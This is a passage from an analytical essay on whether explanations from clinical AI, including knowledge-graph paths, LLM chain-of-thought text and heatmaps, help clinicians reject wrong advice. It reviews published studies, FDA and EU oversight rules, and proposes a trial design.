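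In MYCIN's tetracycline rule, the trace is that the patient is 6 and the limit is 8, and the justification is that the drug stains children's teeth. A graph path mixes the two. The screen presents it as a trace of what the system did, but the genes and mechanisms along it read like a justification. If doctors respond as the auditors did, a path could persuade them with its medical content even when it is a poor record of the system's reasoning. Ye and Johnson measured whether the auditors accepted the advice, not whether they made better decisions with it.

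### When clinicians want an explanation

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The interviews were about a tool that warns staff up to eight hours before a patient is likely to deteriorate. The tool explained each warning with three ranked factors, such as breathing rate, and used no graph paths.

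Six of the 14 said their need for an explanation depended on how complex the patient or the decision was. One nurse contrasted assigning a bed, which needs little explanation, with diagnosing a pneumonia that could be mistaken for chronic lung disease. Half wanted explanations to be short and optional, and ten preferred trends in the patient's condition to isolated readings.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most to junior staff and when a tool is new, and less as people gain experience with it. This is plausible but rests on little evidence. Only two of the 14 participants linked the need for explanations to experience, and only three were junior staff. None of the 14 had used an AI-based decision support tool at work, so their comments about trust over time were predictions.

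In the interviews, participants also saw two explanations of the same warning, produced by different methods. For one patient, the first explanation gave most weight to the vital sign that had set off the alarm, and the second didn't include it. Most participants weren't troubled by the disagreement as long as the warning was right. A senior doctor preferred the explanation that "fits with my ground truth".

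Every warning in the exercise was correct, so participants could tolerate a poor explanation without consequence. A clinician who treats graph paths the same way is unlikely to notice an unfaithful one until the advice turns out to be wrong.

Clinicians may also be poor judges of when they need help. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes an experiment with ten clinicians, nine of whom had at most three years' experience. An interviewer played the patient in three simulated cases. Each clinician worked through all three alone, then could redo them with GPT-4o-mini, which was told to answer only from a small knowledge graph.

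The graph covered epilepsy and pseudohypoparathyroidism, a rare condition in which the body fails to respond to the hormone that controls calcium levels. The resulting low calcium can cause seizures, which doctors may mistake for epilepsy. Two of the three cases were forms of pseudohypoparathyroidism. The third was severe malaria, which the graph didn't cover.

Seven of the ten were so confident about the malaria case that they didn't use the AI. But only four had diagnosed malaria when they worked alone, so at least three of the seven had a different diagnosis. Some of the alternatives, such as sepsis, were reasonable given the findings. The AI couldn't have helped in this case, and the three who consulted it learned only that the information wasn't in its graph. The result still points to a risk in any design that shows explanations only on request, because people who are confident in a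 wrong diagnosis won't ask for one.

The DrugExplorer participants used explanations better. All 12 first judged a prediction from what they already knew, and nine still looked at the explanation afterwards to check their decision. When they didn't know the drug or the disease, they considered whether the path made medical sense. Five said that a path from a disease through a single protein to the drug was strong evidence. One called the longer path through a shared part of the body "more like a correlation rather than a causation".

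A convincing path could also affect how patients are treated. One physician in the DrugExplorer interviews, a pain specialist who often prescribed drugs for unapproved uses, described a plan to find suggested drugs whose explanations made biological sense, confirm the mechanism, check for harmful effects, and then prescribe the drugs to patients for whom the standard treatments had failed. Clinical trials would follow if the drug seemed to work.

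### Confidence and time

The DrugExplorer experiment is the best source on what clinicians make of graph paths. Its 12 participants were five practising physicians, five clinical researchers and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists. Each judged 16 predictions that a drug could treat a particular disease, of which 12 were correct and four were wrong. Everyone saw four predictions with only the model's confidence score and four with each of three explanation displays. GraphMask produced all the explanations, so the displays differed only in presentation.

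| Display | Correct judgements | Confidence, from 1 to 5 | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 54% | 2.4 | 18 seconds |
| Nodes | 54% | 2.7 | over 90 seconds |
| Subgraph | 67% | 3.2 | over 90 seconds |
| Paths | 79% | 3.5 | 58 seconds |

The TxGNN pilot is almost certainly the same experiment, so the two papers should be counted as one result. Huang and colleagues also tested seven men and five women, with an average age of 34, on 16 predictions, of which 12 were correct. They report that explanations raised accuracy by 46% and confidence by 49%. Those are the *relative* gains from the score-only row to the path row (79.2 ÷ 54.2 = 1.46 and 3.54 ÷ 2.38 = 1.49). In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points and confidence by 1.2 points on a five-point scale.

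Many participants found the node display so unlike their own reasoning that they used what they knew to fill in a connection between the drug and the disease. People took five times as long with it as with the score alone and were no more accurate, so the benefit of the path display can't come simply from having an explanation to look at.

An increase in confidence is useful only if it is larger for correct recommendations than for wrong ones. Huang and colleagues found that explanations made experts significantly more confident in TxGNN's correct predictions, but they don't report how explanations affected confidence in its wrong ones.

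Confidence also rose in the pseudohypoparathyroidism experiment, where seven of the ten clinicians felt surer of the first case after using the AI and six of the second. In the malaria case, two clinicians became slightly more confident even though the AI had given them no useful information. They felt it had validated what they knew. Merely consulting a system can therefore increase confidence.

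The two experiments seem to give conflicting results on how much time paths take. Experts took about three times as long with paths as with a score alone, which is unsurprising because a score is a single number, but paths were quicker to read than the other displays. A minute per drug matters little to a researcher choosing candidates for months of laboratory work, though it could be a lot in a busy clinic.

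In the pseudohypoparathyroidism experiment, clinicians reached a diagnosis an average of 135 seconds faster with the AI. But they had already worked through the same cases without it, so they knew the patients' histories and test results. The paper says that these times can't show cause and effect, yet its abstract says that analysis "confirmed that AI assistance significantly reduced time-to-diagnosis".

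### Accuracy and the four wrong predictions

The same repetition affects that experiment's accuracy results. Without the AI, one of the ten clinicians recognised pseudohypoparathyroidism in the first patient, a woman with low calcium. With it, seven did, and one of them identified the exact subtype. The second patient was a girl with the physical signs of the condition but normal blood tests. The paper describes no correct diagnosis of her condition without the AI. With it, four clinicians named the right variant and two more came close.

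These are large improvements, and some are probably real, since most of the clinicians had little idea what the disease was until the AI identified it. But the clinicians also had more time to think about each patient. Nine of the ten saw the woman before the girl, so they could carry the diagnosis over. And an assistant whose graph contains only two diseases gives a strong hint whenever it finds something relevant.

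The experiment also didn't test paths as explanations. The clinicians read ordinary text answers from the language model, and the experiment compared having an assistant with having none. In the 20 attempts at the two rare cases, the AI failed to help in three but never gave misleading information, so the results don't show what the clinicians would have done with a wrong answer.

The DrugExplorer experiment included wrong predictions, so it could have answered that question. Each of the 12 participants made four judgements with each display, for a total of 48 per display. They got 26 right with only a score and 38 right with paths. That is an average improvement of one judgement per person, and the p-value for accuracy was 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

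Accepting every prediction would have given 75% accuracy, because 12 of the 16 were correct. Experts who saw only a score did considerably worse, and experts who also saw paths did slightly better. The paths may have helped experts tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. They may also have made experts accept more predictions, which would raise accuracy when three quarters of them are correct.

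Neither paper reports how often the experts rejected the four wrong predictions, and the overall score is consistent with very different rejection rates. If the wrong predictions were spread evenly over the displays, 12 of the 48 judgements with paths were about wrong drugs. The table shows the two extreme ways to get 38 judgements right under that assumption, and what would happen if the experts behaved the same way with a list on which only a quarter of the drugs were correct.

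| Effect of the paths | Correct drugs accepted | Wrong drugs rejected | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy if a quarter are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept nearly everything | 36 of 36 | 2 of 12 | 79% | 38% |
| Experts catch every mistake | 26 of 36 | 12 of 12 | 79% | 93% |

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Most experts said they wouldn't rely on the predictions without an explanation, which favours the less flattering interpretation. They may have rejected many good drugs when they saw only a score, and the paths may then have persuaded them to accept these. However, Wang and colleagues saw no sign of blind trust, and Huang and colleagues write that paths helped experts "identify failure points" better than other displays did, though they give no numbers for this.

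The proportion of correct predictions matters because drug repurposing is mostly a search among unproven ideas. The researchers needed predictions with known answers to score the experiment. In real use the answers are unknown, and far fewer than three quarters of a model's new suggestions may work.

Later papers have overstated the result. Nunes and colleagues cite TxGNN as demonstrating that explanations can improve "clinical decision accuracy", but the experts in the pilot were judging whether a drug might treat a disease. They were not assessing a patient and had no patient-specific findings, such as an eGFR of 28, to consider.

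The existing data could show how the experts handled the wrong predictions. Huang and colleagues recorded all 192 judgements, so someone would only need to count how many wrong drugs the experts accepted with each display.

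## Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

Rules on medical AI in both the US and the European Union depend on clinicians being able to recognise bad advice. The US rules also rest on the assumption that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation can review it independently. The small studies of graph paths can't test this assumption because they contain almost no data on how people handled wrong recommendations. The three larger randomised experiments described here do test it, but with heatmaps, written explanations and example images instead of graph paths.

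### What the FDA asks for

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law from 2016, excludes decision support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software can't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It has to work from medical information, such as test results and guidelines. It has to support a clinician's decision without directing it. It also has to let the clinician "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the clinician doesn't rely primarily on the software. Software that fails any of these criteria is a device, and the FDA can regulate it as one.

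The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, gives nonbinding recommendations on how a developer might meet the last criterion. The table compares them with the path from the metformin example: patient → has → type 2 diabetes → treated by → metformin.

| What the FDA recommends providing | Does the path provide it? |
|---|---|
| the intended user, patients and purpose | no |
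| the patient data that the software needs | only the diagnosis |
| how the developer built and validated the algorithm, and on what data | no |
| how the logic applied to this patient | only if the path is faithful |
| missing or unexpected patient data | no |
| sources, with a date or version | only if it includes provenance |

The path alone would therefore fall well short, although the software's labelling could fill some of the gaps. One of the FDA's examples is a program that ranks depression treatments using results from clinical studies. Like the metformin path, the program doesn't identify considerations such as the warnings and contraindications on the drug labels, which is partly why the FDA counts it as a device.

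In another example, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram but gives no information about the key variables that influenced its suggestions. An unfaithful path is arguably worse, because it gives the clinician the wrong variables. But the guidance doesn't recommend that developers test whether a path is faithful. It suggests only that some developers may need usability tests, which could show that clinicians understand a path but not that it is faithful.

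A fuller display might well pass. It would need the rules that fired, the patient's eGFR, the label's contraindications with their date, and a summary of how the system performed in testing. The system would also have to offer more than one drug where several are suitable, because the FDA expects options, not a single directive. (It doesn't intend to enforce this where only one option is clinically appropriate.)

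The FDA guidance defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss something because no alert prompted them. The FDA's main concern is time pressure, so software for urgent decisions can't meet the last criterion. For other decisions, the FDA assumes that clinicians can use their own judgement if they have enough time and information. The guidance cites only one source on automation bias, a 2004 conference paper.

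### What the EU will require, and when

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed for human oversight. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, also requires systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output, but neither article requires a reason for each recommendation.

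A graph path could count as one of the "interpretation tools" mentioned in Article 14, but it wouldn't satisfy the article by itself. An unfaithful path would undermine the article's purpose, because a clinician who mistakes it for the system's reasoning has misinterpreted the output. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them (Article 86, as adopted in 2024). But that right covers a separate list of uses, such as recruitment and emergency triage, that leaves out most diagnostic or prescribing software.

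The oversight rules won't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, the start date that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets for high-risk AI in regulated products. That is a year later than planned, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley. The date for the separate list of uses is 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

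These requirements may not apply to medical devices at all. *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes a proposal to move devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly. The Commission would have to pass a further act to apply any of them to devices. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the proposed device reform, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the day of the committee's vote, 3 December 2026, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members carry out independent inspections, so they have a commercial interest in keeping the stricter rules, but the warning may still be right.

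### Heatmaps and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) is the benchmark study on wrong advice. In this experiment, 457 US hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. They first worked without AI and were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. To test explanations, the researchers showed only some of the clinicians heatmaps that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray behind each prediction.

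| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased models, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left clinicians performing worse than they did with no AI.

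A graph path might help clinicians reject wrong advice more than a heatmap does. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a model's output but not what the model inferred from it, so a clinician has little to disagree with. A path consists of statements that a clinician can check, as does a written explanation, so experiments with text are a closer comparison than experiments with heatmaps.

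### Written explanations for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a brief standard answer, a differential diagnosis listing five possible conditions, each with a short justification, or a "chain of thought", which was a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis.

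Radiologists who saw the model's chain of thought were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group shown the standard answer. But the study's results on wrong advice give little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists agreed when GPT-4 was right | Radiologists agreed when GPT-4 was wrong |
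|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Differential diagnosis (first choice) | 65% | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |

(The ranges arise because the paper reports cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately.)

Radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw a chain of thought as when they saw the standard answer. The chain of thought did make them more likely to accept correct diagnoses, which is a benefit but doesn't protect against errors. Only the differential diagnosis gave a clearly different result on wrong advice, and that result was much worse.

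Part of the gain also came from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right with the chain of thought and 15 with the standard answer. The chain-of-thought group still did better after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant advantage on the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, with accuracy of 94.0% for the chain of thought, 95.8% for the differential diagnosis and 89.6% for the standard answer. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format made the most difference.

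In the result most relevant to graph paths, radiologists in the chain-of-thought group accepted 94.0% of correct diagnoses that came with incorrect explanations, compared with 90.8% when the explanations were also correct. If they had used the explanations to decide whether to trust the diagnoses, incorrect explanations should have made them more doubtful. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the text. Either way, they might just as easily accept a plausible graph path that had nothing to do with the recommendation.

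All these figures come from only a few cases. The chain of thought was wrong in four, the standard answer in five and the differential diagnosis's first choice in seven, and these weren't all the same cases. "Agreed" means that the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, so it includes radiologists who would have made the same mistake alone. The standard answer averaged 63 words, and the paper's example includes reasons for the diagnosis, so the experiment mostly compares short explanations with long ones rather than testing an explanation against none.

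Differential diagnoses did poorly, even though listing alternatives seems like an obvious way to make people think harder. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so the reader stops looking for a sixth. A graph display with ten paths to ten drugs could have the same effect. If the right answer is "none of these", or a drug missing from the graph, a longer list may make the omission harder to notice.

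### Skin disease: primary care doctors and non-experts

An MIT-led study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 compared people with and without medical training. Zewe describes it for MIT's news service in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Non-experts judged whether a mole in a photograph was cancerous. Primary care doctors had the harder task of giving a differential diagnosis of a skin disease. Participants saw the AI's prediction alone or with one of three explanations: similar images, a heatmap, or an account of the reasoning written by a language model.

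Non-experts became more accurate with every type of assistance, largely because they deferred to a model that was usually right. They deferred most when they had a written explanation, and found these explanations more convincing when vague or generic. This is a concern for graph paths because many of their edges have vague labels such as "associated with".

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), an article in a health technology publication, reports that with written explanations, non-experts' accuracy rose by 13.4% when the AI was right and fell by 21.1% when it was wrong. With only the AI's answer, accuracy fell by 14.6% when the AI was wrong. Explanations made wrong advice more harmful and often made people more confident in the wrong answer.

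The doctors resisted wrong advice much better. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, thinks this is because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion. He may be right, but this is hard to square with the large losses in Jabbour and colleagues' hospital experiment, whose participants were also clinicians. The tasks may partly explain the difference, since a doctor listing several possible skin diseases can add the AI's wrong suggestion without dropping the right one.

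Explanations didn't clearly improve the doctors' accuracy either. Accuracy rose by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with a written explanation. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation, but DHInsights notes that the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that explanations made them worse. With explanations, however, the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. A doctor who knows when to be unsure may ask a colleague or order another test, which an experiment with a single image can't measure.

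Participants who saw the AI's explanation before making their own diagnosis deferred to it more, and the researchers suggest asking for the person's own view first. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved doctors' accuracy, while suggestions that came after a doctor had formed a hypothesis made little difference. The two findings are compatible if early advice has more influence, whether it is right or wrong. A hospital might then prefer to show its system's advice early if the system is very accurate, and later if it is less accurate.

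### How often the AI has to be right

If an explanation increases both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice, its value depends on how often the advice is correct. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right. For the non-experts with written explanations,

net change in accuracy = 13.4 × p − 21.1 × (1 − p)

This is zero when p = 21.1 ÷ (13.4 + 21.1) = 0.61. The AI would have to be right more than about 61% of the time for people to do better with its explained advice than without AI.

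| AI is right | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | −3.9 points |
| 60% | −0.4 points |
| 70% | +3.1 points |
| 80% | +6.5 points |
| 90% | +10.0 points |

The calculation assumes that both figures are percentage-point changes from the accuracy of unaided people on the same kinds of cases. DHInsights doesn't specify this. If they are relative changes, the break-even point depends on how accurate people are without the AI. For example, if unaided people are right in 70% of the cases the AI gets right and 50% of the cases it gets wrong, the changes would be +9.4 and −10.6 percentage points, and the break-even point would be about 53%.

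A hospital that already has an AI system needs to compare the bare recommendation with the recommendation plus an explanation. When the AI is wrong, adding the explanation lowers accuracy by a further 6.5 points (21.1 − 14.6). When the AI is right, the explanation raises accuracy, but the amount is unknown because DHInsights doesn't report how much accuracy rose with the AI's answer alone. If that rise was 10 points, the explanation adds 3.4, and the AI must be right more than 6.5 ÷ (6.5 + 3.4) = 66% of the time for the explanation to improve accuracy overall. If the rise was 12 points, the explanation adds only 1.4, and the threshold is 82%. An AI system can therefore be accurate enough to help people even when adding explanations would make their decisions less accurate.

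Accuracy also gives all mistakes equal weight. The non-experts improved mostly by recognising harmless moles, but missing a cancer is usually much worse than sending someone for an unnecessary check. If each answer lost to wrong advice counted three times as much as each answer gained from correct advice, the first threshold would rise from 61% to 83%.

These thresholds don't apply directly to clinicians using graph paths, but the same method can be applied to them. The likely value of p varies greatly between uses. A system that checks prescriptions against a well-tested list of contraindications could be right nearly every time. A model that proposes new uses for old drugs, however, will be wrong about many of them, so its explanations need to be much better at exposing errors.

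### A trial for graph paths

To test whether graph paths help clinicians reject wrong advice, a trial would have to vary the path while keeping the patient and the recommendation the same. Suppose a typing error sets the rule-based metformin system's minimum eGFR to 20 instead of 30, so it wrongly recommends metformin for the patient with an eGFR of 28. The trial could randomly assign each clinician to one of four displays.

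| Display | What accompanies "recommend metformin" |
|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | nothing |
| Faithful path | eGFR 28 → above the minimum of 20 → metformin not blocked; type 2 diabetes → treated by → metformin |
| Plausible but unfaithful path | metformin → lowers → liver glucose production → raises → blood glucose → high in → type 2 diabetes |
| Path with counter-evidence | the faithful path, and the label's contraindication below an eGFR of 30 |

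Every clinician would also see the patient's record, including the eGFR, so any of them could reject the advice. A reader who knows the correct limit can see the mistake in the faithful path. Every fact in the unfaithful path is true, but the system's rules never use the mechanism it describes.

The researchers would have to establish which paths are faithful before the trial, using the system's own record or a removal test. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that the clinicians' decisions can't settle this afterwards. Doctors outside the trial should also rate the paths for plausibility, so that the researchers can match faithful and unfaithful paths on plausibility as well as length. In some cases, only the unfaithful path should mention the decisive test result. Otherwise the faithful path might do better only because it draws attention to that result.

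The wrong recommendations should include some caused by a missing rule as well as some caused by an incorrect one. If the system had no kidney rule, its faithful path would contain only true statements about diabetes and metformin. That path might then be no better than the unfaithful one at revealing the problem, and only the counter-evidence would help. The counter-evidence would have to come from a separate source, such as the current drug label, because the system's graph wouldn't contain it.

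Half the recommendations could be correct, and the display should include some counter-evidence for these too. For example, if metformin is correctly recommended for a patient with healthy kidneys, the display might show a warning that it commonly causes nausea. If warnings appeared only with wrong advice, clinicians would learn to reject anything with a warning, and the display would look far more effective than it is.

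Each clinician should use only one display, since someone who has just seen a contraindication will probably look for one in the next case. Researchers could measure clinicians' accuracy without AI on a few separate cases, as Jabbour and colleagues did. Showing them the same patients twice would give them extra time and familiarity with each case, which was a problem in the pseudohypoparathyroidism study.

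The main result would be the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians accept. The researchers should report it next to the share of correct recommendations that clinicians reject, because a useless display that made people reject everything would score perfectly on the first measure. They should also record how long clinicians take and report their confidence separately for right and wrong advice.

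Such a trial would need more people than most studies of explanations have had. Suppose clinicians accept 30% of wrong recommendations when they see no path, roughly the rate among the radiologists, and 20% when they see a good one. If each clinician judged eight wrong recommendations, a trial would need about 62 clinicians per display, or 250 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes a correlation of 0.1 between judgements by the same person. The difference between faithful and unfaithful paths may well be smaller. Detecting a fall from 25% to 20% would take about 230 clinicians per display, or more than 900 in total. With fewer clinicians, finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter to them.
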